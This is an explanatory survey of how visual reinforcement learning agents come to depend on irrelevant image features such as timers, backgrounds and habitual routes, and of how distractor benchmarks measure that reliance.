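# Spurious Features and Distractor Sensitivity in Visual Reinforcement Learning Agents

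## What counts as an irrelevant feature when an agent learns from images

In visual reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act from images, such as frames from a robot's camera or a video game screen. These images contain far more than any one task requires, and agents often come to depend on irrelevant details such as moving leaves, changing light or a ticking clock in the corner. In *DMC-VB*, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) describe agents that learned from recorded data as "often remarkably brittle" to small changes in background or camera viewpoint.

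Researchers use the term "distractor" for anything in the observation that varies but has no bearing on the task. The term covers several quite different situations, and a remedy that works in one can be useless or harmful in another.

### Learning from reward and learning from an expert

At each step, the agent gets an observation (here, an image) and picks an action, and the environment produces a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2024) lays out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the value function gives the expected return from a particular state under a particular policy.

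In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. A reinforcement learning agent receives only a reward, and its earlier actions affect which situations it meets next.

Behavioural cloning goes back to supervision. An expert performs the task, a log stores each observation o_t next to the expert's action a_t, and training pushes the policy to reproduce the action. The loss that Ortiz and colleagues use is the plain squared error:

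L = E ‖π(φ(o_t)) − a_t‖²

An irrelevant image feature can influence a policy when it correlates with reward in reinforcement learning, or with the expert's actions in behavioral cloning, which uses no reward.

The φ in that formula is the encoder, the part of the network that compresses an image into a short vector, the representation, on which the policy then acts. For a simulated cart with a pole on it, *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) lists an observation of five numbers when the agent reads the physical quantities directly, and of 3 × 84 × 84, or 21,168, when it reads an image. A single frame doesn't show speed, so the encoder usually receives several consecutive frames at once. Ortiz and colleagues stack three, and found the stacking crucial when they tried removing it.

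### The test beds and algorithms that keep coming up

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of simulated physics tasks that much of this research uses, such as swinging a pole upright, making a two-legged figure walk, and bringing the tip of a two-joint arm to a target. Almost every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000 and can be compared across tasks. The agent observes physical quantities by default but can be given images instead. The return of an agent that observes the true quantities gives a rough ceiling for one that learns from pixels.

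The other common test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games.

SAC (soft actor-critic) is the usual baseline algorithm for continuous control. It trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return of each action. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) starts from an image-based version in which the actor and critic share one encoder and the same reward-driven loss trains all three.

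The Dreamer family learns a world model, a network that predicts future representations and rewards, and then trains the policy on the model's predictions. Dreamer learns its representation largely by reconstructing the image. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that, for a self-driving car, this training objective gives as much weight to reconstructing the leaves on the trees as to reconstructing the traffic lights. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) describe the newest member, Dreamer 4, as a video tokenizer that compresses each frame and a dynamics model that predicts what comes next. Freed and colleagues left Dreamer 4 out of their comparison because it is meant for a different purpose, learning many tasks from recorded human demonstrations.

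### The exogenous block model

Most of the theory and many of the benchmarks rest on one formal definition of a distractor, from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021). The paper illustrates it with an agent that walks along a path beside a pond in a park and sees through a camera. The agent's position on the path matters, but the images also show irrelevant ducks, ripples and changing sunlight, and there are vastly more possible arrangements of ducks than positions on the path.

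Formally, the environment has a hidden (latent) state z with two parts:

z = (s, ξ)

Here s is the task state and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the noise. The environment draws the observation x from a distribution that depends on both, x ~ q(· | s, ξ). The agent receives x and never z. Three conditions then say what makes ξ noise. The first two sit together in the transition rule:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

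The action a affects s but not ξ, and neither part influences the other. The reward R(s, a) does not depend on ξ. Efroni and colleagues call such an environment an exogenous block Markov decision process (EX-BMDP). Here ξ is exogenous noise, a part of the world that changes by itself and does not affect the reward.

The definition allows ξ to be predictable from one frame to the next. Ducks, for example, swim along smooth paths that an observer could learn to predict fairly well. This makes them a harder problem than camera static, because any learner trained to predict the next image can improve its predictions by modeling the ducks.

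The word "block" refers to an extra assumption: two different latent states never produce the same image. Each observation therefore identifies the state behind it, and an inverse map q⁻¹ from images back to z exists. Put a second map D after it, one that keeps s and drops ξ, and the result is what Luo and colleagues call the oracle encoder:

φ*(x) = D(q⁻¹(x)) = s

An encoder achieves perfect denoising if it gives two images the same representation exactly when they share a task state. An encoder that maps every image to zero ignores all distractors, but it does not qualify because it also gives images with different task states the same representation.

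A policy built on a perfect encoder would act the same against any background. This is the goal, though no practical method guarantees it.

The block assumption can fail, so a drop in return under a distractor does not prove that the agent learned the wrong thing. Freed and colleagues give as examples low image resolution, and backgrounds or camera movements that overlap with the agent's own movement. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a world-model paper that adopts the same formal setup, says that its approach works for "extraneous background pixels or noise" but could not handle something that covers up the task itself. If a passing truck hides the traffic light, the light's color is not in the frame, so better filtering won't help, though memory of earlier frames may.

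### Irrelevant is not the same as uncontrollable

Efroni and colleagues describe s as the information the agent can manipulate, while Luo and colleagues describe it as the task-relevant part. The two descriptions often refer to the same thing, but not always, which causes problems later.

A feature can be relevant even if the agent cannot control it. In the Control Suite's reaching task, the target appears at a random spot and no action moves it, but the reward depends on where it is. Traffic lights are similar, since a driver cannot change them but must obey them. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) describes a subtler case, in which a robot arm has a red block and a blue block in front of it. The blocks' positions and weights belong in the agent's state along with the arm, because the arm can push the blocks. Their colour does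 not affect how anything moves. But if the task is to fetch the red block, an encoder that kept only what governs movement would discard the colour, which the agent needs to tell the blocks apart.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) sorts features into four groups by whether the agent's actions affect them (controllable) and whether they determine the reward or the best action (relevant). Ducks are neither controllable nor relevant. The reaching target is relevant but not controllable, and in Pendharkar's small synthetic experiments, several training objectives that don't use reward failed to keep this kind of feature.

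The formal model is therefore best read broadly, so that the task state s is whatever determines rewards and the effects of actions, whether or not the agent can move it. The transition rule allows this, since a target that stays put satisfies p(s′ | s, a). But the model doesn't determine a unique s. Moving the ducks into s would still satisfy every equation, and *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) notes that one environment can have several valid splits. People want the smallest s that works.

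### Clutter, progress cues and traces of the last action

**Clutter** is the clearest kind of irrelevant feature. For example, a video may play behind a running figure, but the footage has no bearing on how well the figure runs. Luo and colleagues use a still photograph, a video, or fresh random noise in every frame as clutter in their tests. The formal model was made for this case and covers it completely.

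Clutter can hurt even though it misleads nobody. It uses up capacity and training data. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, show how far this can go without any images at all, by appending irrelevant numbers to the six that describe a two-joint arm. SAC reached a return of about 925 when it got only the true six. With six irrelevant channels added it reached 748, and with fifty it reached 12. (The fifty were a harsher mix, as some of them imitated the real joints and some drifted with time.)

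**A progress cue** is something that correlates with reward during training without causing it. In a game where the player earns points by moving forward, an on-screen timer is a progress cue because the clock and the score both rise during the episode. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an agent that had focused on such a display in Sonic the Hedgehog. The Control Suite contains a more extreme example, an option that recolours the simulated body in proportion to the reward. The option is meant as a visual aid for people, but if it is left on while an agent trains from pixels, the images reveal the reward.

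The timer fits the formal model. It runs independently of the agent's actions and doesn't affect the reward, so it belongs in ξ, and a perfect encoder would drop it. (If the game ends when time runs out, the clock matters and belongs in s, so the same pixels can be a distractor in one task and essential in another.) But the model describes causation, while a learner has only correlations to work with. At any fixed moment, the clock is unrelated to how well the agent is doing. Training pools all the moments of all the episodes, though, and in the pooled data the clock and progress rise together. Liu and colleagues built distractors on this principle, using a ramp that depends only on elapsed time, and those signals still correlated with the agent's actions.

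A scrolling background is harder to classify because it responds to the agent's actions. In a side-scrolling game, the hills slide left when the character runs right, so ξ alone cannot describe the scenery. Song and colleagues model the image as a combination of two functions of the same state. One produces the character and monsters and is the same in every level, while the other produces the scenery and changes from level to level. The exogenous model can still represent this if ξ is the choice of scenery, fixed for the whole level, and s determines how far it has scrolled. But defining distractors as features the agent's actions don't affect would exclude the hills.

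**A trace of the agent's own last action** is the third case. Examples are a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes and an on-screen display of the button a player just pressed in a game. The brake light has no effect on the road and earns no reward, but it depends on the action, which the transition rule forbids for anything in ξ. The light therefore has to go in s, and the oracle encoder keeps it as if it were part of the task. So the exogenous model can't treat this kind of feature as noise.

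In a related test of exploration, *CIG* (2026) modifies small grid-world games so that the visible floor takes on new random colours each time the agent issues the "drop" action. The agent controls when the colours change but not what they become. Liu and colleagues leave distractors that depend on the policy to future work.

Spurious features, such as timers, hills and brake lights, correlate with reward or with the right action during training but do not cause it. This correlation can break as soon as the agent meets a new level or drives for itself. A policy that scores well in training by relying on such a feature is a shortcut. Background video is usually a distractor but not a spurious feature.

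### What to do with a trained agent

The distinctions above matter most to someone who suspects that a trained agent relies on irrelevant features. The first test is to change the part of the image that should not matter, keep the task state the same, and compare returns. The usual summary is the generalization gap, the return on the training environments minus the return on unseen ones.

A gap is only a sign that something is wrong. The next step is to locate the cue by covering or altering parts of the image one at a time until the agent's behaviour changes.

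When an agent fails against a new background, its encoder may no longer extract the task state correctly. Alternatively, the encoder may still work while the agent competently pursues something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The kind of cue also matters. A method that discards whatever the agent cannot control will remove irrelevant ducks and timers, but it will also remove a traffic light that the agent needs to see. It will keep a brake light because the agent controls it, even if the light is irrelevant to the task.

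It makes sense to choose a remedy only after that, and then to run the test again. The choice of distractors matters in this second test. Freed and colleagues, for instance, score their agents on background videos kept out of training. Luo and colleagues object that most earlier studies tested only on new backgrounds, which mixes up the ability to cope with noise at all and the ability to cope with unfamiliar noise. They test on both the training distractors and held-out ones. An agent that fails on the training backgrounds never learned to filter them, while one that fails only on new backgrounds learned something specific to the training ones.

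## Which irrelevant cues reward training picks up, and why

Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for cases where an agent does well on its training images and badly on new ones even though only the task's appearance has changed. Their main example is an agent that focused on the on-screen timer in Sonic the Hedgehog.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

The agent trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving horizontally through them. Once its reward reached 5,000, Song and colleagues tested it on 11 levels it had not trained on. They also drew saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and score in the top left corner, the scrolling clouds and the background textures.

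Highlighted pixels are weak evidence, so the two interventions matter more. In one, a new agent saw only the scoreboard, not the platforms or enemies, and still reached a reward of 5,000 in training. In the other, a black rectangle covered the scoreboard throughout training, and mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for agents with a small convolutional network (NatureCNN) and from 1,130 to 1,250 for those with another standard network (IMPALA).

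The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are modest. Even with the scoreboard covered, reward on new levels was only about a quarter of the training figure, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the test episodes started from several points within each level. The agents did use the timer to some degree, but most of their trouble with new levels had other causes.

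### Why gradient descent keeps the cue

Song and colleagues write their two-part model of the image, shared content plus level-specific scenery, as

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the task state, θ identifies the level, f gives the shared content, g_θ gives the scenery, and h combines the two. Rewards and dynamics don't depend on θ, so a policy that used only f would do equally well on every level. But within a single level, the scenery can reveal as much about the state as the character does, and the reward doesn't favor using one over the other.

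A small example shows what happens next. Suppose the correct action is simply the number s, and the agent observes two numbers, s and θs. Its policy is a weighted sum:

a = w₁·s + w₂·θs

Training minimises the squared difference between a and s, starts from weights of zero and uses only one level, with θ = 1. The two inputs are then identical, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount at each step and stops when they add up to 1, at (0.5, 0.5). The training error is then zero, so neither longer training nor more examples from the same level would change the weights. But in a new level with θ = −1, the action is 0.5s − 0.5s = 0 for every s.

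If the cue is three times as large, the agent observes s and 3θs. The gradient on the second weight is then three times the gradient on the first, and training ends at (0.1, 0.3), which is again perfect for θ = 1 because 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. With θ = −1, the action is 0.1s − 0.9s = −0.8s, nearly the opposite of the correct one. The larger cue carries no more information than the smaller one, but gradient descent produces a policy that depends on it more.

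Training on both levels fixes this. With the original cue, zero error requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both. The mix of levels still affects how quickly training reaches this solution. If one example in a hundred comes from the level with θ = −1, gradient descent first moves close to (0.5, 0.5) and then covers the remaining distance about a hundred times more slowly, so a training run can easily end before it reaches (1, 0).

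Song and colleagues prove a more general version for a one-step linear-quadratic regulator, a simple control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The system starts at a random state s₀, the action moves it to s₀ + a₀, and the cost is half the squared distance from zero, so the best action is −s₀. The observation stacks two linear transformations of the state. One is the same in all levels, while the other is random in each level and has many more dimensions. Gradient descent changes the policy only along directions that occur in the training observations. The policy therefore keeps its random initial weights in all other directions, and some of those weights respond to the level-specific part of the observation in new levels.

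Starting from zero avoids that leftover, but the policy still splits its weight between the shared part and the scenery. After m levels, the solution puts a weight of m/(m+1) on the shared part, which is 1/2 for one level (as in the example), 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten. Two levels were enough in the example because the second exactly reversed the cue. The theorem assumes that different levels have no scenery in common, so each new level only dilutes the policy's reliance on scenery. This favors spreading a fixed number of training frames over more levels.

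### Clocks and memorised action sequences

A timer predicts the right action when the game is deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. An agent can then tell its situation from the time and play well without looking at anything else.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* includes a test of how far memory alone can go in Atari games. That 2017 paper presents the Brute, an algorithm that stores every history of actions and observations it has tried and follows the best one so far. The comparison is with DQN (deep Q-network), which learns from images to estimate the return of each action. The experimenters then ran both algorithms again with "sticky actions", a rule under which the game ignores the chosen action 25% of the time and repeats the previous one. The average scores were:

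| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five games, but its scores collapsed in all five once sticky actions made the games slightly unpredictable. DQN's scores barely changed. Because DQN was also trained with sticky actions, this result shows that it can learn without determinism, but not that a DQN agent trained on the deterministic game ignored timing. In experiments with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

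A common precaution is to start each episode with a random number of idle steps, but this is weaker than it looks because the game is still deterministic afterward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* lists methods like the Brute as still performing well under it.

### Correlations that the agent creates itself

Sometimes an environment's designers create the correlation, as in the platform game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent can also create one by settling into a routine, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

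Suau and colleagues trained agents in a T-shaped maze where the agent receives a green or purple signal once, at the start, and must walk to the goal of the same colour. Once the agent has a fixed route for each colour, it can infer the colour from its location instead of remembering the signal, without losing reward. They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one route to the other, and agents that had trained without ice could no longer pick the correct goal.

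The learning algorithm made a large difference. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains only on recent experience from its current policy. Its return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agent settled on its routes. DQN trains on a buffer of past experience, which includes exploration from before its policy settled. It did well in this maze with a buffer of 100,000 steps but got worse with one of 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, though random noise was not enough in another environment tested. These results fit the arithmetic above, since off-route experience corresponds to the θ = −1 examples and the corrective pressure weakens when such examples become rare.

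Suau and colleagues argue that the same mechanism explains several cues that other researchers had reported separately, including timers, body postures and sequences of previous actions. Each is a reliable guide to the state only while the policy stays the same.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, looked for the problem in simulated robots. They let one trained agent control a robot for a while, then had another trained agent take over and continue for a set number of steps without falling. PPO agents on the humanoid robot failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests and 81.6% of the time after taking over from other PPO agents. For SAC the figures were 0.92% and 38.0%. On the four-legged Ant, PPO agents failed only about 3.5% of the time after taking over from other PPO agents. Each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in its own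 fixed posture. These results show that narrow experience makes agents fragile, but not whether an agent that fell after a takeover had relied on a misleading cue or had never practised in that posture.

In the follow-up *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) traced part of the problem to the training signal. Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to a score, which can be the action's expected return, Q, or its advantage, which is Q minus the average value of the situation. For example, in a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, moving right from the last square before the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it reaches this square.

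If training uses Q, every visit with a key reinforces "move right", and the few visits without a key have no effect because their score is 0. The agent can learn to move right on that square without ever checking for the key. If training uses the advantage, and the value estimate depends only on location, moving right scores 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. For an agent that picks the best action 90% of the time, the scores are 0.006 and −0.994, so each rare mistake affects training far more than each routine success.

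In three small gridworlds, agents trained on advantages coped with detours, unlike agents trained on Q-values. Larger batches helped the Q-trained agents in two of the three. Most PPO implementations use advantages but rescale them within each batch. Suau found that this rescaling removes the benefit, which may be why PPO did badly in the earlier experiments. The analysis assumes discrete states and actions, and Suau draws no conclusions about complex or high-dimensional tasks such as learning from images.

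### Value estimates depend on the level

Many agents use one encoder for both the actor and the critic. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing an encoder brings irrelevant cues into the policy, because estimating the return takes more information than choosing an action.

"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" gives an example from Ninja, one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark whose levels are generated by a program. Two levels open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform but different backgrounds, and in both the right move is to go right. A trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward is 10 points at the goal, and future rewards count for less the further away they are. With a discount factor of 0.99 per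 step, for instance, the first opening is worth about 7.9 and the second about 6.1. Only incidental details of the opening screen, such as the background colour, distinguish the short level from the long one, so a critic that predicts these values accurately must have memorised which background goes with which level. When the actor shares the critic's encoder, it receives those details as input too.

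Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones and had less accurate value estimates. This fits the argument, but the number of levels could cause both trends on its own. Their ablations are better evidence. They gave the critic a separate network, which meant the critic's error signal no longer helped the actor learn useful features. To replace that signal, they trained the actor's network to predict advantages. With PPO's score set to 100, this agent scored 162.3 on unseen Procgen levels. Versions that kept a single network, or that had the actor's network predict values, generalised less well in the four games they compared.

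A further loss stopped the output of the actor's encoder from showing which of two frames came earlier in an episode. It raised the score from 162.3 to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6, so it added almost nothing once the networks were separate.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the asymmetry between actor and critic by estimating how much information each representation contains about which training level the agent is in. Compared with a shared encoder, separate PPO networks had 20% less of this information in the actor's representation and 35% more in the critic's. The separated agent also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so size doesn't explain its advantage. They also prove an upper bound on the generalization gap that shrinks as the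 actor's representation contains less information about the level.

But two findings by Garcin and colleagues complicate this explanation. Having the actor predict advantages made no noticeable difference to performance in their experiments, and Raileanu and Fergus had already admitted that they lacked a firm theoretical argument for why it should help. Algorithms that deliberately train the actor's representation on value estimates also do well. This seems to depend on the data, because training the actor on values improved performance only when the batches were large and drew on varied experience, which made what the actor learned about value more likely to hold in every level. The harm therefore probably comes from learning things that are true of only one level, rather than from value information as such.

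The critic can also influence a separate actor through the data. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's representation held 37% more information about value after the split, although it was not trained on value. The increase came from the critic's estimates steering the policy toward situations whose images contained more of this information, not from the actor getting better at extracting it. This steering generally lowered performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, also treats the choice between shared and separate networks as a trade-off, since sharing saves computation and can improve the representation.

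### Simple and conspicuous features

In the linear example, two equally useful and equally large cues got equal weight, but neural networks can weight equally useful cues unequally. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on classification data in which several features, some simpler than others, each predicted the label perfectly, then randomised one group of features at a time. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the networks to guessing (a score of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect), while randomising all the complex ones left the score at 1.00. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, and this held across several architectures.

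*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes, in theory, how this can happen over the course of training. The true rule in its setting is an exclusive-or, which no linear model can learn. A simpler spurious feature competes with the true one during training and eventually suppresses it. Deep Feature Reweighting, a supervised repair method, assumes that a network has learned the true feature even if it mostly uses the spurious one, and suppression would undermine that assumption.

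Simplicity may explain why agents pick up the Sonic timer, which sits in the same place in every frame and has digits that always look the same, whereas a platform can appear anywhere. But the Sonic experiments didn't vary how simple the cue was, so they can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of correlation alone. The opponent's paddle in Pong may be a similar case, since it follows the ball and is much larger. The supervised evidence is also limited. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because "feature" is hard to define in natural images, and their own proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm from the same bias even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut,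 because one group of examples was more complex for the model than another.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an experiment without images, comes closer to showing that reward training forms such associations. It studies language models that learn by reinforcement to use a search engine and a Python interpreter. In training, factual questions came with an irrelevant cue, a pair of answer tags, and usually called for a search, while mathematics questions called for Python. When a mathematics question had the tags, the agent ran a search.

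### Larger networks and the limits of supervised theory

Experiments by Song and colleagues mostly suggest that extra parameters help agents generalise, although Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, blame memorisation on networks with too many parameters. In the linear-quadratic problem, Song and colleagues inserted extra linear layers, which add parameters without letting the policy represent anything new, and the generalization gap shrank. Wider and deeper networks also generalised better in some simulated control tasks and in CoinRun, though the effect depended on the task and the activation function.

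They also ran a test in which the agent received only the level-specific part of the observation, so it could score only by memorising levels. NatureCNN memorised 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA memorised two but not five, and a larger IMPALA with more layers couldn't memorise even two. The larger IMPALA also generalised best of the three in their other tests. Their explanation is that the extra layers bias gradient descent toward simpler policies.

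Increasing network size alone does not solve the problem, however. Song and colleagues trained image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all reached the maximum training score of 10, but they scored between 3.0 and 6.5 on new levels. Residual networks with 50 and 152 layers both scored 5.5 on new levels.

Supervised learning theory, which should predict such gaps, predicted them poorly. Bounds based on the size of a network's weights grew far too quickly as layers were added, even in the linear case. Measures of how confidently a policy prefers its chosen action weren't reliable predictors either, because a policy can be confident in many situations and still earn little reward.

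The mechanism in the linear example carries over to reinforcement learning, since it needs only gradient descent and a cue that matches the right answer in the training data. Remedies from supervised learning carry over less easily. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. An agent that never leaves its usual route has no such examples in its data, so it would have to collect them first.

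## Building a distractor test for continuous control

Simulators compute the physics and reward separately from the image, so it is easy to change the image without changing the task. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) alters only the rendering of six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, changing the background, object colours and camera position.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, work out what such a test measures. Suppose the policy π reacts only to the current observation o, and let v stand for the visual settings. If the task state s produces image o with probability O_v(o | s), the agent takes action a in that state with probability

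π_v(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_v(o | s)

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the agent's return under the settings v equals the return of π_v in the underlying task. The task is the same for clean and distracted images, so any gap in return between them comes from how the agent acts in each state.

### What to vary

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) replaced the black background of Atari games and the floor under simulated robots with videos of driving cars. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) then introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Two of its four tests, color_easy and color_hard, randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body. In the other two, natural videos replace only the sky (video_easy) or everything behind the body, including the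 floor (video_hard). *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) also added graphical variety to the Control Suite, and the Distracting Control Suite added the moving camera.

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader benchmark. It covers locomotion, table-top manipulation, driving, indoor navigation and control of a robot hand, and it varies appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body. The last two are not strictly distractors, because replacing a highway with a roundabout, or one robot arm with another, can change the right action and its effect. A drop in performance under these changes therefore doesn't show that the agent relied on something irrelevant. None of the algorithms tested handled either change well.

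Newer benchmarks include DMC-VB and Distracting Meta-World, both from 2024, and KAGE-Bench from January 2026. KAGE-Bench uses a two-dimensional platform game rather than continuous control, but its design carries over. Each of its 34 pairs of training and test settings changes one known aspect of the image, so any drop in performance must come from that change. With a standard PPO agent, new backgrounds and image filters often severely reduced the success rate, while changes to the character's appearance did little harm.

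*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) follows the RL-ViGen protocol with seven distractors: object colour, background colour, background video, camera position, light position, light colour and a light that circles the agent. Someone checking a particular agent only needs to test the distractors that will vary where the agent is going to work.

### How strongly to vary it

The Distracting Control Suite sets the strength of camera and colour changes with a number β between 0 and 1. For the camera, β limits three angles (sideways, upward and roll) to 90° × β each, and the distance can range from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original. For colour, β is the most that each red, green and blue value may differ from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

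| β | Largest camera angle | Camera distance (original = 1) | Largest shift per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 18° | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 54° | 0.7 to 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 |

The background distraction is usually scaled differently, by the number of videos in use, from 0 to 60. At the start of each episode, the suite picks a video and a starting frame at random. Using more videos adds variety but doesn't make any single image differ more from the original. For one experiment, Stone and colleagues therefore varied the strength directly by blending the video with the original sky, with weight β on the video and 1 − β on the sky.

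After 500,000 environment steps of training on clean images, plain SAC reached an average return of 265 over the six tasks. SAC+RAD, which trains on randomly cropped images, reached 836. QT-Opt, which learns a value function and searches for the action with the highest value, reached 372 alone and 820 with the same cropping.

When only the test images were altered, the best methods lost half their score at a camera scale of 0.2, which moved the camera at most 18° off. They also lost half at a background weight below 0.1, where the original sky still made up more than nine-tenths of its blend with the video. Colours had to change much more, to a scale of 0.6, to do comparable damage.

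These half-score points are more informative than a score at one fixed strength, because a single strength is often too mild or too harsh to separate methods. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) left out color_easy because earlier work had already solved it. At the other extreme, in the harder of Stone and colleagues' two combined tests with moving distractors, plain SAC averaged 86 and all six methods fell between 86 and 103, too narrow a range to rank them well.

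The half-score points also show that the same scale value can be harder for one type of distractor than another. The combined tests set the camera and colour scales to the same value, although a scale of 0.2 is severe for camera changes and mild for colour changes.

### Still or moving distractors

A distractor can stay fixed for a whole episode or change from frame to frame. In the suite's moving version, the colours and camera drift randomly within their limits, and the video plays forwards and then backwards to avoid sudden cuts.

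Agents trained on clean images showed no visible difference between still and moving distractors. When distractors were also present in training, agents scored higher with moving cameras and playing videos than with still ones, possibly because they saw a new picture in every frame instead of one per episode. But when Stone and colleagues combined all the distractors at the harder setting, the moving version was harder. QT-Opt with cropping averaged 165 with still distractors and 103 with moving ones.

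The effect also varied by task. In the easier combined test, the same method scored higher with still distractors than with moving ones when spinning an object with a finger (711 versus 393), but lower when reaching for a target (181 versus 428). It is safest to run both versions, or at least the one that resembles the agent's future surroundings.

### Distractors in the test only, or in training too

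Altering only the test images shows whether a trained agent depends on the features that changed, so this test suits an audit of a finished agent. Adding distractors during training shows whether a learning algorithm can learn to handle them, which is probably more useful when choosing an algorithm for a cluttered environment.

In Stone and colleagues' experiments, training with distractors helped most with backgrounds, somewhat with camera changes, and barely with colours. When agents trained on more videos, they did worse on those videos because there was more to learn to ignore. Their score on 30 unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off, and adding more footage of the same sort did not close the remaining gap.

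Zhang and colleagues drew training and test backgrounds from the same 840 videos, so their scores cannot show whether an agent learned to ignore video in general or only that footage.

### Combining distractors

Distractors can lower an agent's score more in combination than their separate effects would predict. In the easier test with moving distractors, QT-Opt with DrQ, a variant of cropping that averages over two crops, kept 84% of its clean score under camera changes, 93% under colour changes and 83% under background changes. With all three together it kept 33%, about half the 65% expected if the effects were independent (0.84 × 0.93 × 0.83).

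Stone and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, across four methods, two strengths, and still and moving distractors. The combined score was below the product in every one. The gap was sometimes small, as for SAC+RAD in the easier test with still distractors, where the product was 24% and the combined score was 22%. It was generally larger when the distractors moved.

An agent that passes a separate test for each distractor may still fail when all the distractors change at once, as they would outdoors. A combined test therefore gives a more realistic estimate of performance, but it can't identify which change caused a failure, so the separate tests are still needed for diagnosis.

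### How many seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different agents. On the clean walking task, Stone and colleagues report 762 ± 184 for SAC+RAD over five seeds. The 184 is a standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the standard deviation between runs was about 410. Four runs near 950 and one near 10 would produce almost exactly these figures. Five seeds are too few to reliably separate this score from the 648 of QT-Opt with cropping.

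Park and colleagues used ten seeds and reported both the mean and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few extreme runs, but either average can hide failures. For the world-model agent TD-MPC2 on four robot manipulation tasks, the mean under distraction was 40.2 and the interquartile mean was 1.7. Nearly all of the mean came from one task, putting a peg into a hole, on which the agent averaged 157, while it averaged less than 2 on each of the others. Publishing the scores for every task and every run avoids the problem.

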